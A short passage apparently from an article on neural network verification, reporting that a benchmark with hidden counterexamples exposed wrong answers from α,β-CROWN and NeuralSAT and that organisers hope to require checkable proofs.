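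Programming errors are a separate risk. One competition benchmark contains properties with hidden counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer on it and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, gave eight. On ordinary benchmarks, a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. In the long term, the organisers want to require tools to output proofs that others can check, much as Qian and Platzer's checker can be used to check Taylor-model flowpipes.
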